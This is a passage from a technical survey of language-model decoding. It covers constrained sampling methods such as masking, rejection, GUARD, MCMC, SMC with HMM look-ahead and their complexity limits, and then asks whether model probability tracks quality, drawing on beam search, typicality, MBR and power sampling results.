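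In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) show how much masking can distort a model's output. They asked Mixtral-8x7B for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, which it wrote correctly about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar that allows any five-digit string beginning with 1, but only 00000 among those beginning with 0. With masking, only 30% of the strings ended in 1. Whenever the model began with 0, the mask forced it to complete 00000, a string to which it had assigned extremely low probability.

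The exact rule for the next token is

probability of token under the target ∝ p(token | text so far) × c(text so far + token)

where c is the chance that the model, left to continue freely, would finish with a valid output. In the tree, c is 0.1 after X and 1 after Y, which gives the correct weights of 0.06 and 0.4. Masking replaces c with 1 whenever it is above zero. The remedies below either correct for this after generating complete outputs or estimate c in advance.

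### Rejection sampling

The simplest remedy is to sample from the unmodified model until an output passes the check. The accepted outputs follow the filtered target distribution exactly. This takes 1/Z draws on average, where Z is the probability that an output passes, so the four replies need 2 draws and the tree needs 2.2.

Rejection also works for tilted targets if the highest possible reward is known. The program accepts an output with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), so it always accepts an output with the highest reward and accepts others less often. For the four replies with graded scores of 0 to 3, this takes 5.9 draws on average when β is 1. When β is 0.1, it takes 20, about the number needed to see reply D once. The average never exceeds one divided by the total probability of the top-scoring outputs, so exact sampling from this target takes no more draws on average than waiting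 for a top-scoring output.

But Z can be tiny. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (Anaya Gonzalez, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was asked for test scripts for the database program SQLite, only 2 of 500 obeyed the paper's grammar. At that rate, each valid script takes 250 draws on average. Length makes this worse. If each line independently has an 80% chance of being valid, a valid 20-line output takes 87 draws on average and a valid 100-line output takes about five billion.

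### A trained proposal with rejection

Fewer draws are needed if they come from a model that passes the check more often. Kim and colleagues use this idea in a method called GUARD. They train a copy of the model towards the filtered target with the distributional policy gradient, then sample from the copy until an output passes. The copy is the proposal, the distribution from which the program draws before it checks anything. They prove that

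KL(target ‖ proposal) = KL(target ‖ final output) − ln(acceptance rate)

The left-hand side, which training minimises, is therefore the sum of the remaining distortion and a measure of the effort required. The table compares the reference model with the drifted generator from the earlier sections on the four replies. The drifted generator returns B 80% of the time and A 10%.

| Proposal | Acceptance rate | KL(target ‖ proposal) | KL(target ‖ final output) | −ln(acceptance rate) |
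|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Drifted generator | 0.90 | 0.385 | 0.280 | 0.105 |

The drifted generator needs only 1.1 draws per output, but rejection only removes A, so the final mixture is 89% B, 9% C and 2% D instead of the target 60%, 30% and 10%. GUARD therefore guarantees that every output obeys the rule but only approximates the target, and more sampling does not improve the approximation.

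In the main experiment, a 30-token text from the small model Gemma-2B had to contain the word "amazing". The base model's acceptance rate was 0.0023, or one text in 435. GUARD raised the rate to 0.416, so an accepted text took 2.4 draws on average, and the forward KL divergence from the target to the final output was 0.63. A cruder sampler, which let the model write freely and forced the word in at the end if it was missing, had a divergence of 6.06.

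Prompting the model to use the word also raised the acceptance rate without any training, but the accepted texts were less varied than the target's and tended to use the word near the beginning. Kim and colleagues got the best results by starting with prompted samples and then training towards the target. In a second test, GPT-2 had to end stories that opened gloomily with a sentence that a classifier judged happy, and the acceptance rate rose from 0.005 to 0.306. Masking could not enforce this rule, because no single token makes an ending happy or unhappy.

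Training the proposal also takes samples, and each proposal is specific to one rule. The training budget in the "amazing" comparison was 800,000 samples. Plain rejection would turn 800,000 draws into about 1,840 texts that follow the target exactly, so GUARD reduces sampling only for someone who needs more texts than that.

### Reweighting complete drafts

A program can correct the proportions among valid outputs by weighting them. Importance resampling draws N drafts from a proposal and gives each a weight equal to its unnormalised target probability divided by its probability under the proposal. It then returns one draft at random, with probability proportional to its weight. The soft version of best-of-N works this way, with exp(score/λ) as the weight.

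Masked decoding is a convenient proposal because every finished draft is valid. In the tree, the valid X output has a weight of 0.06/0.6 = 0.1 and the Y output has a weight of 0.4/0.4 = 1. The decoder can compute these weights with almost no extra work by multiplying the total probability of the tokens it left unblocked at each step.

Markov chain Monte Carlo, or MCMC, uses the same information one draft at a time. The program keeps a current output, proposes a replacement, and accepts it with probability

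min(1, [P(new) × q(current | new)] / [P(current) × q(new | current)])

Here P is the unnormalised target probability and q is the chance of proposing one output from the other. Z cancels because it would appear in both the numerator and the denominator. If each proposal is a fresh masked draft, a move from X to Y always succeeds, while a move from Y to X succeeds one time in ten. The table shows how often the tree's final output begins with X, for the same number of drafts.

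| Masked drafts | Importance resampling | MCMC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 40% | 38% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 16% | 13% |
| Target | 13% | 13% |

Both methods approach the target as the number of drafts grows. Plain rejection is better than either for this tree because it produces an exact sample after an average of 2.2 draws. Reweighting becomes worthwhile when valid outputs are rare, as with the SQLite scripts.

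Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues tested three kinds of proposal for MCMC. One discards the current text and starts again, as in the table. Another cuts the text at a random point and rewrites everything after it. The third also cuts and rewrites, but is more likely to cut where the model is uncertain. On short programs and sentence parses, starting again worked best, with ten steps reducing the estimated KL divergence by an average factor of 5.1 compared with masking alone. The average factor was 2.1 for random cuts and 2.4 for cuts that favoured uncertain points.

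They then used the samples to look for software bugs. They gave 100 samples from each method as starting inputs to a fuzzer, a program that mutates inputs to run as much of another program's code as it can. After an hour, masked inputs had reached 28.3% of SQLite's code branches, and MCMC inputs with cuts at uncertain points had reached 33.7%. For a program that reads XML files, the figures were 10.7% and 12.8%.

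These gains are a practical argument for better sampling, because a fuzzer needs varied inputs more than one excellent input. They do not show that the filtered target is the best target for fuzzing. Among the three MCMC variants, those closest to the target reached slightly less code. The experiment also used only one language model and two programs.

How well MCMC works depends heavily on its proposals. Kim and colleagues tried a version that proposes complete outputs from a trained model and found that it converged too slowly to be practical. Each step required sampling until an output passed the check, so it took as much computation as a full run of GUARD. Anaya Gonzalez and colleagues avoid this repeated sampling because their grammars allow masking.

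### Estimating the chance of a valid ending

Reweighting complete drafts wastes computation, since the decoder has to finish even the outputs that begin badly. An estimate of c would let it avoid bad beginnings. Park and colleagues estimate c from earlier samples, using a method called ASAp. It starts as ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removed along every path it has taken. In the tree, the first visit to X shows that nine tenths of the probability after X goes to invalid continuations. From then on, the method chooses X 13% of the time.

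Real grammars have far more paths. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) explains that ASAp works well when a few errors account for most of the invalid probability. The paper adds that the number of possible errors can grow exponentially with length, and ASAp must discover each one separately. When there are many to discover, ASAp becomes about as slow as rejection. For the SQLite scripts, the distribution of 100 ASAp samples was further from the target than the distribution produced by plain masking.

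Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) works on several partial outputs, called particles, at once. At each token, the program extends every particle, weights it, and resamples, copying promising particles and dropping poor ones. With enough particles, the results converge to the target, but masking alone doesn't identify poor particles early. A particle that begins with X is weighted as highly as one that begins with Y until their endings are generated.

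Dang and colleagues use a hidden Markov model (HMM) to provide the warning. This is a much simpler model trained to imitate the language model. An HMM moves between a fixed number of hidden states, and each state determines the chances of the next token and the next state. A program can therefore work backwards from the end of the text and compute, for every state, the total probability of reaching a valid ending. This method does not work on a language model, because its next token can depend on everything before it.

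They express the rule as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that reads a text and accepts or rejects it, and combine it with the HMM to help choose each next token. In the tree, a single particle would be enough if the estimate of c were perfect. If the HMM put c at 0.2 after X instead of 0.1, the decoder would choose X 23% of the time, and the weights would have to correct a twofold error instead of a tenfold one.

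The table below shows accuracy on 1,000 requests that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer with a correctly formatted function call. Slowdown is the time per token relative to unconstrained generation.

| Method | 2 particles | 16 particles | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 68.2% | 69.7% | 1.08× |
| Look-ahead, small HMM | 68.6% | 71.5% | 3.1× |
| Look-ahead, large HMM | 69.2% | 71.6% | 10.2× |

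The gain is about two points with 16 particles, and the small HMM provides nearly all of it. Part of the gain comes from avoiding unfinished outputs rather than from getting the proportions right. Ordinary masking lets an output keep opening brackets until it runs out of tokens, and almost 5% of its outputs were invalid even with 16 particles. Dang and colleagues also tested a stricter mask that blocks any token from which the output can't finish within the token limit. On database queries with eight particles, this mask reached 69.0%, against 69.1% for the HMM version and 67.2% for ordinary masking, and it reduced speed by only 10%. For a user who wants correct queries, finishing within the limit seems to matter more than fidelity to the target.

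The same HMM can serve many rules, which is an advantage over GUARD's proposal. Dang and colleagues trained one in only a few hours on one graphics processor. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) extends an earlier HMM method to nondeterministic automata, which can describe some rules with exponentially fewer states than deterministic ones.

In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) estimate c with less compute than other recent methods. Masking software already tracks its position in the grammar, so they train a very small model to predict from that position and the candidate token whether the output will end up valid. They train it on 1,000 outputs per grammar, each labelled by whether it parses. During generation, the decoder adds the logarithm of the predicted probability to the token's logit.

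On the tested grammars, the forward KL from the target was up to 113 times lower than with masking and up to 235 times lower than with ASAp, with almost no extra running time. However, ASAp had only 100 samples per grammar to learn from. The correction accounts for the grammar but not the meaning of the text, and no later step removes its errors, so unlike SMC, it does not approach the target when given more running time.

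A different type of model can make part of the problem exactly solvable. A diffusion language model fills in many positions at once over a series of steps, predicting the positions independently within each step. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) proves that one such step can be sampled exactly under a constraint expressed as a finite automaton. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead keeps the mask and trains the model under it, with a reward for each complete output and a KL penalty. If the penalty works as intended, the optimum is the filtered target multiplied by exp(reward/β) and rescaled, so this approach combines maximising a reward with sampling from a target distribution.

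### Limits that hold for every method

None of these methods is both exact and fast for every rule, and there are proofs that none can be under standard assumptions in computer science. Kim and colleagues consider a fast model that writes a logic puzzle followed by a proposed solution, and a fast check that accepts only correct solutions. If another fast token-by-token model matched the filtered target exactly, its probability for a puzzle would be above zero if and only if the puzzle had a solution. Computing that probability would therefore be a fast way to tell whether any puzzle has a solution, which is impossible unless P = NP, and most computer scientists doubt that P = NP. So in general, training cannot produce a model that matches the filtered target exactly.

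Even a very simple rule can make Z hard to compute. In *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, Pachet and Roy (2026) study the requirement that an output have exactly a given length. They construct a model that generates m random bits and treats them as a proposed solution to a logic puzzle. The model stops there if the solution is correct and generates one more token if it is not. The probability that the output has the shorter length is the number of correct solutions divided by 2^m, so computing Z amounts to counting the solutions. Counting them is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

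Rejection sampling produces exact samples without computing Z, although Pachet and Roy treat the difficulty of computing Z as an obstacle to exact sampling. Their construction still shows why sampling is hard. If only one of the 2^m candidates is correct, rejection sampling takes 2^m draws on average, and any fast exact sampler would solve the puzzle with its first output.

These results don't favour maximising over sampling, since Pachet and Roy also prove that finding a model's most probable output is NP-hard. Both maximising and sampling need approximations in the worst case. Some rules are still easy to handle. For example, the model can continue from a required beginning. Rules that an automaton can check are also easy for models with a limited number of states, which is why the HMM is useful.

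The problem is harder when the generator has to learn the rule from examples. Kalavasis, Li and Zampetakis (2026) analyse this case in *PAC Learning to Sample* (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). An unknown rule from a known class divides n-bit strings into valid and invalid ones, and the learner sees valid strings drawn uniformly at random. With high probability, it must produce a sampler whose distribution is close to uniform over all the valid strings. Repeating the examples therefore fails when there are many more valid strings than examples.

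The uniform target is a strong simplification, because a language model's filtered target keeps very unequal probabilities. The results also describe worst cases within a class of rules, so they do not show that any particular writing or coding task is hard.

With unlimited computing time, a moderate number of examples is enough, so the barrier is computation. Learning to recognise valid strings does not remove that barrier. Suppose 1,000 of the roughly 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits are valid. A classifier that wrongly accepts one string in a trillion is extremely accurate by the usual measure, but it accepts about 10¹⁸ invalid strings. A uniform draw from the strings it accepts will therefore almost never be valid.

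Earlier work had shown that learning to sample can be fast with three tools. The first is an online learner, which makes few mistakes when predicting labels for a sequence of examples chosen by an adversary. The second samples from, and approximately counts, the strings that satisfy any *known* rule in the class. The third is a learner that needs only averages over the data. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, the online learner is not always necessary, because there is a class of rules for which online learning is infeasible but learning to sample is fast.

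They also show that a weaker tool, which only has to find a rule that fits a given set of labelled examples, can replace the online learner. The sampling tool must then handle strings that satisfy up to n rules at once. The algorithm starts with a rule that fits the valid examples but may accept far too much. It samples from that rule, treats the samples as invalid, since nearly all of them will be, and finds another rule that fits both sets. Requiring both rules cuts the number of accepted strings by at least half. The algorithm repeats this until the accepted set is not much larger than the true one, and the learner that uses averages then removes most of the remaining errors. The algorithm combines fewer rules if the rule-fitting tool needs few invalid examples.

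In general, quickly learning to sample from an unknown rule requires the ability to sample from combinations of rules. Kalavasis and colleagues prove this by assuming that a secure form of digital signature exists, in which each message has only one valid signature and seeing signatures on random messages doesn't help anyone forge a new one. Under that assumption, there is a class of rules for which a program can quickly fit a rule to labelled examples, learn from averages, and sample exactly from any single known rule, but no fast algorithm can learn to sample from an unknown rule in the class.

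## Whether the model's own probability is a good proxy

The model's own probability is the easiest proxy to compute. Greedy decoding, beam search and low temperatures all use it, on the assumption that more probable outputs are usually better. The first strong evidence against that assumption came from machine translation.

### Wider beams and empty translations

A wider beam finds more probable translations, but they can be worse. Translation researchers often measure quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human reference. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a survey, plots BLEU against beam width for an English–German model. The score peaks at a width of ten and then falls, as the translations become shorter than the references.

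Beam search is approximate, so errors could come from the search or from the model's probabilities. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, separated the two by running an exact search, which always finds the model's most probable translation, on 2,169 English sentences.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to reference | Missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
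| Greedy | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For just over half of the sentences, the most probable German translation (the mode) was the empty string. Beam search produced good translations because it usually missed the mode. Even a beam of width 100 missed it for 54% of sentences. The mode was empty for almost all sentences longer than 40 tokens. With a larger, highly tuned model, it was still empty for 26% of sentences.

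Each token multiplies an output's probability by a number below one. If a model gives every token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.6, the whole translation has a probability of about 1 in 27,000. An empty output with a probability of 1 in 10,000 is therefore more probable than the good translation, although ordinary sampling would almost never produce it. A few faulty examples in the training data might be enough to explain that probability.

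Stahlberg and Byrne then tried to correct for length. When they required each translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source, many of the modes were still less than half as long. Dividing the log-probability by the length gave translations of about the right length, but exact search with this score reached a BLEU of 36.4, compared with 37.0 for an ordinary beam of width ten. (These scores are higher than those in the table because the slower searches covered only about half of the sentences.)

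However, when they restricted the exact search to translations of the same length as the human reference, the most probable translations scored 37.9, slightly better than those beam search found. Much of the failure in translation comes from comparing outputs of different lengths, and the probabilities are more useful once length is fixed.

### Typical sets

Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argue that such results discredit the search for the mode more than the model itself. They trained models to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and drew 1,000 samples for each sentence. On news articles, the distinct English–German translations among the 1,000 samples covered only 7% to 9% of the total probability on average. For Nepali and Sinhala, which have much less training data, test samples covered less than 1%.

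The beam-search output appeared among the 1,000 samples for just under half of the German and English news sentences, and for only 5% to 8% of the sentences in the other language pairs. The empty string was also rare, appearing about once in 1,000 samples when it appeared at all. But on text like the training data, the samples as a group matched human translations fairly well in length, word frequency and word order, and better than beam-search outputs did.

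Eikema and Aziz connect this to typicality in information theory. Suppose a coin has a 90% chance of landing heads and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, with a probability of about 1 in 38,000. Any particular sequence with 90 heads and ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are 17 trillion of them, with a combined probability of 13%. Sequences with between 85 and 95 heads have a combined probability of 94%.

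The typical set consists of the sequences whose log-probability is close to the average. For this coin the average is −32.5, while the mode, 100 heads, has a log-probability of −10.5 and so lies far outside the typical set. Samples nearly always come from the typical set. A language model's outputs can behave the same way, because a long text contains many places where the model could reasonably have chosen a less likely word. The most probable text may include none of these less likely words, even though good writing includes some of them.

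This explains why the mode can be unlike the model's other outputs, but it doesn't show whether the mode is a good output. A run of 100 heads is unlike a typical series of 100 coin tosses, but it is the best possible result for someone who wins a pound for each head. The mode is a bad output only if it lacks something that users want and typical outputs have, such as enough words to translate the whole sentence.

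### Human ratings of probable text

Zhang and colleagues tested the link between probability and quality. In their study, 146 crowdworkers rated 100 GPT-2 continuations of news text and similar passages on a five-point scale from "Terrible" to "High Quality". All the continuations were 30 tokens long, so a bias towards short outputs can't explain the results.

Ratings rose with log-probability up to about −58 and then fell, a decline in quality that Zhang and colleagues call the "likelihood trap". Over 30 tokens, a log-probability of −58 is a geometric mean probability of about 14% per token. Very improbable continuations tended to be nonsense. For a prompt about the Atlanta Falcons, a continuation at −74 was reasonable sports reporting, while one at −14, or about 63% per token, mostly repeated the prompt.

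The curve is based on only 20 averages of five sentences each, and using a single turning point for all prompts is misleading. In one test, less than 0.5% of samples were more probable than the turning point, but for some other prompts nearly half were. A continuation of a formulaic text can be both highly probable and good. Log-probability is therefore better for comparing outputs for the same prompt than outputs for different prompts.

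Even for one prompt, readers can prefer one sample to another with the same total probability. In another experiment, raters clearly preferred samples drawn at a temperature of 0.7 to samples from the unadjusted model that had the same total probability. A likely reason is that the total does not show whether the low probability is spread across many tokens or concentrated in a few. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.46 each have about the same joint probability as nine at 0.9 and one at 0.001, but the single very unlikely token is more likely to be a mistake.

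### Truncated sampling

Top-k and top-p remove very low-probability tokens before sampling. This is useful if a very low probability is a sign that a token may be a poor choice, and it doesn't require the most probable continuation to be the best.

The model's least likely tokens are unreliable because of how it is trained. Training minimises forward KL, which penalises the model heavily for giving almost no probability to a token that then appears, and far less for spreading a little probability over thousands of poor tokens. If these poor tokens have a combined probability of 2%, the loss per position rises by only about 0.02, but the chance of sampling at least one of them over 100 tokens is 87%. Each one sampled also becomes part of the text from which the model continues, so it can lead to more.

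Top-k keeps a fixed number of tokens. That number may be too large after "The capital of Peru is", where one token has nearly all the probability, and too small at the start of a café name, where hundreds of tokens could work. Top-p (nucleus sampling) keeps few tokens in the first case and many in the second.

Zhang and colleagues compared these methods using over 38,000 paired ratings of nearly 10,000 samples. Sampling from the unadjusted model gave the most variety and the lowest quality. At high levels of variety, the usual decoding methods performed about equally well. At low levels, top-p did best, followed by top-k and then temperature.

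Truncation can't correct a model that gives a high probability to a bad output. If the four replies were single tokens, top-p at 0.9 would keep A, B and C and remove D, which is acceptable. The probability of A, which is unacceptable, would rise slightly to 0.53.

### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding, or MBR, uses the model's distribution in another way. It returns a single output, as a maximiser does, but it chooses the one most similar to the rest of the distribution instead of the most probable one. Speech recognition and older translation systems used it long before Eikema and Aziz applied it to random samples from neural translation models. Their version has three steps:

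1. Draw S outputs from the model without any adjustment.
2. Compare each output with all S samples, using a similarity measure u, and average the results.
3. Return the output with the highest average.

In symbols, with y₁ to y_S as the samples and h as the candidate, the program returns

arg max over h of (1/S) Σ u(yₛ, h)

Minimum Bayes risk decoding treats each sample as a possible correct answer and chooses the candidate that scores best on average against them. An empty translation scores badly, even if it has the highest probability, because it resembles none of the others. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of samples, so 30 samples need 900.

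A modified version of the four-reply example shows how MBR can avoid the mode. Suppose that A is still the mode, with a probability of 0.40, and that B, C and D have probabilities of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06. Let the similarity be 1 for identical replies, 0.5 for two different acceptable replies (B, C and D), and 0 for A and any acceptable reply. The average similarity to a random reply is then 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 0.48 for B and 0.40 for A. MBR chooses B because its partial similarity to C and D raises its average above A's.

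With the original probabilities, A would beat B by 0.50 to 0.40, just as it wins a majority vote.

The result depends on what counts as similar. If u is 1 for identical texts and 0 otherwise, a text's average similarity is its probability, and exact MBR returns the mode, as Eikema and Aziz point out. If u is instead 1 for outputs with the same final answer and 0 otherwise, the average similarity is the share of samples with that answer, so the method is majority voting. Suppose one solution has a probability of 0.3 and ends in 15, while five others have a probability of 0.14 each and all end in 12. The mode is the solution ending in 15, but majority voting returns 12, which has a total probability of 0.7.

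Eikema and Aziz tested MBR with 30 samples. They used METEOR, another measure of overlap with human translations, both to compare the samples with each other and to evaluate the chosen translations. The table shows METEOR scores on the test sets. "Smoothed training" is a common variant of training that keeps the model from becoming too confident.

| Method | German | Nepali and Sinhala |
|---|---|---|
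| One sample | 23.6 | 21.8 |
| Beam search | 37.1 | 24.3 |
| Beam search, smoothed training | 37.4 | 25.9 |
| MBR | 34.4 | 26.0 |

MBR did much better than a single sample in both groups, so the distribution contained useful information that one sample couldn't provide. MBR did worse than beam search on German, which had plenty of training data. On the other languages it beat beam search on the same model, but its lead over beam search with smoothed training was only 0.1 points. MBR also had an advantage because it chose translations using METEOR, the same metric used to evaluate them.

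*Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) found this advantage for other measures too. A similarity measure that favoured short translations made MBR's translations too short, and one that rewarded coverage made them too long. In the paper's experiments, MBR did not generally beat beam search.

MBR was much better than beam search at avoiding certain serious errors. When about 10% of the training examples had a copy of the source sentence instead of a translation, beam search left around half of the test sentences untranslated, while MBR left under 10%. MBR also produced fewer translations that had nothing to do with the source. Such errors resemble few of the other samples, so MBR is less likely to choose them. Drawing more samples steadily improved MBR, whereas widening the beam eventually made translations worse.

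### Power sampling

The evidence in favour of probability is newer and comes mostly from mathematics and programming. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried to match the results of reward training without any reward or training. They sampled from the power distribution, which raises the probability of each whole output to a power α and rescales the results:

q(y) ∝ p_ref(y)^α

They did this because they suspected that reward training mainly concentrates probability on solutions that are already likely under the reference model. If so, sharpening the reference model's distribution directly should have a similar effect.

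The power distribution is one of the tilted targets described earlier. Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, note that it is the optimum of KL-penalised reward training when the reward is the reference model's own log-probability. The tilt exp(ln p_ref/β) equals p_ref^(1/β), and multiplying it by p_ref gives a power α of 1 + 1/β. A power of 4 therefore corresponds to a β of one third.

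Lowering the temperature token by token does not produce this distribution, so Karan and Du used Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their program works in blocks of 192 tokens:

1. Extend the current text by one block, at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and rewrite everything after it, at the same temperature.
3. Accept or reject the new version with the usual MCMC rule, using p_ref⁴ as the unnormalised target.
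4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1.

For mathematics problems, this generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The user still sees a single answer, and nothing checks whether it is correct.

The table compares this procedure with GRPO on three sets of questions: MATH500 (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions). The figures are percentages of correct answers on a single attempt.

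| Model | Test | Reference model | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| | HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| | GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
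| | HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| | GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came within four points of GRPO on mathematics for both Qwen models and beat it on programming. But the GRPO models had trained only on mathematics, so the programming results don't show how power sampling compares with reward training for programming. GRPO also left Phi-3.5-mini worse at programming than before, so the 60-point difference for that model is a poor measure of what power sampling can do.

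Much of the improvement came from the low temperature alone. In the first row, lowering the temperature added 19.4 points, and power sampling added another 5.8 but used nine times the compute. Power sampling did preserve variety better than GRPO. On MATH500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's for every k above one and eventually matched the reference model's as k increased.

In *Scalable Power Sampling*, Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026) replaced Karan and Du's repeated rewriting with short look-ahead samples, which estimate how probable each candidate's continuations are. Their method was up to about ten times faster and at least as accurate. They also tested majority voting over 16 samples. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, voting scored 78.9%, above both their method (75.8%) and GRPO (78.5%). With the general Qwen2.5-7B, voting scored 67.0%, below their method's 70.8%. Majority voting, which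 doesn't use the probability of a complete solution, is therefore competitive with power sampling on problems with a short final answer.

### Testing the power distribution itself

These gains do not show that the power distribution is a good target, because the samplers may not be reaching it. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the samplers behave more like a search for probable text. As α rose, Karan and Du's method increasingly accepted rewrites just because they were more probable. Power-SMC, a sequential Monte Carlo version, started with 64 partial outputs, but its final outputs came from only six different beginnings.

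Talwar and colleagues tested the power distribution without these samplers by training a model to match it. They minimised the reverse KL with RLOO, raising α in stages from 1.5 to 4. They also tried best-of-N, scored by average log-probability per token, and a variant that copies the most probable partial outputs every 64 tokens. The table shows accuracy on MATH500.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini |
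|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0 | 73.1 | 38.9 |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1 | 75.4 | 41.7 |
| Power-SMC | 70.6 | 76.9 | 46.6 |
| Best-of-N, average log-probability | 67.2 | 77.0 | 43.8 |
| Best-of-N, copying partial outputs | 70.0 | 76.9 | 45.6 |
| Trained to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4 | 43.6 |

Training helped the Instruct model, which had already learned to follow instructions. Its accuracy on GPQA rose to 41.0%, compared with 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. The trained Phi-3.5-mini model was worse than Power-SMC on mathematics and no better than low-temperature sampling on GPQA. The base Qwen model collapsed into outputs that were much too short.

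That collapse resembles the empty translations. Suppose an empty output has a probability of 0.001, while 500,000 good outputs share 0.5 and about five million poor ones share the remaining 0.499. Raising every probability to the power 1.5 increases the good outputs' share from 50% to 73%, because each good output is ten times as likely as a poor one. At a power of 2, their share falls to 32% and the empty output has 65%. At a power of 4, the empty output has practically all of the probability. A sampler that never reaches the empty output would appear to work well despite this problem.

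The critique is persuasive that matching the target more closely is dangerous, but it leaves the size of the benefit uncertain. The accuracy table reports results for Power-SMC, not for Karan and Du's own sampler. The training loss equals the reverse KL minus ln Z, and Z is unknown, so the loss does not directly measure how close a model is to the target, although Talwar and colleagues present it that way. A falling loss shows that the model is getting closer, but not how far away it still is. Some of the poor results could therefore come from incomplete training.

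Another follow-up is evidence against the claim that simple selection explains most of the gain. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026), which shares its main title with Karan and Du's paper, keeps the original algorithm but changes where it cuts the text. The new version cuts more often where the model's uncertainty has just risen, since the approach to a solution is often decided at these positions. On MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this raised accuracy from 73.1% to 79.0%. The paper also compares this sampler with best-of-N, again scored by average log-probability, using about the same number of tokens for each method. Across two models and three tests, the sampler beat best-of-N with ordinary samples in all six comparisons and best-of-N with low-temperature samples in five.

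The original sampler does less well in such a comparison. In Tomihari and Sato's experiments with the same model, it averaged 71.4% on MATH500. Choosing the most probable of only four low-temperature samples, again by average log-probability per token, gave 75.6% with less computation. Ji and colleagues, however, found that choosing the most probable of 32 samples did no better than a single low-temperature sample. Differences in how the two studies drew or scored the samples may explain the different results. Talwar and colleagues found that using total instead of average log-probability lowered best-of-N accuracy on the base Qwen model from 67.2% to 62.6%.

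These results suggest that probable solutions are often better in these tests, and that a good search can exploit this. They give little reason to want exact samples from the power distribution. The best-performing score is often the average log-probability per token, which the power distribution does not use.

### When probability tracks acceptability

Tomihari and Sato give a precise condition for when sharpening helps. Let R(α) be the average acceptability of outputs drawn from the power distribution. Then

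dR/dα = Cov(acceptability, ln p_ref)

where the covariance is over outputs from the power distribution at the current α. If each output is either acceptable or not, the covariance is positive when acceptable outputs have a higher average log-probability than unacceptable ones. To test this, they gave MATH500 solutions artificial rewards with different degrees of correlation with log-probability. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance, and it was negative when the covariance was negative.

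The four replies fail the condition. Before any sharpening, the average log-probability of the acceptable replies is −1.59, while A's is −0.69.

| Reply | Power 1 | Power 2 | Power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (unacceptable) | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

At a power of 4, the generator returns the popular error 88% of the time.

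Ji and colleagues constructed an example where sharpening helps. A model asked for 2 + 2 either plans its answer or guesses. Planning and then answering 4 has a probability of 0.38, planning and answering 5 has 0.02, guessing 4 has 0.33 and guessing 5 has 0.27. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of these probabilities raises the chance of a correct answer from 71% to 86%, because the most probable complete output is correct. Majority voting would do even better with enough samples, since the model already gives the right answer most of the time.

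The covariance can also change sign as α rises. In the example with the empty output, it is positive at first, because good outputs are more probable than poor ones, and becomes negative once the empty output has enough weight. This would explain why moderate sharpening often works best. Ji and colleagues got their best results at powers of 4 and 5 and worse ones at 8, and translation likewise worked best with a moderate beam width.

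The model's own probability is most useful for tasks where correct outputs resemble one another, errors vary, and the model already performs reasonably well on the subject. School mathematics, short programs and translation between well-resourced languages mostly meet these conditions, if the outputs being compared have similar lengths. The benefit may be much smaller for models that have already had reward training. When Ji and colleagues applied their method to a model already trained with GRPO, accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 49.2% to 50.2%.

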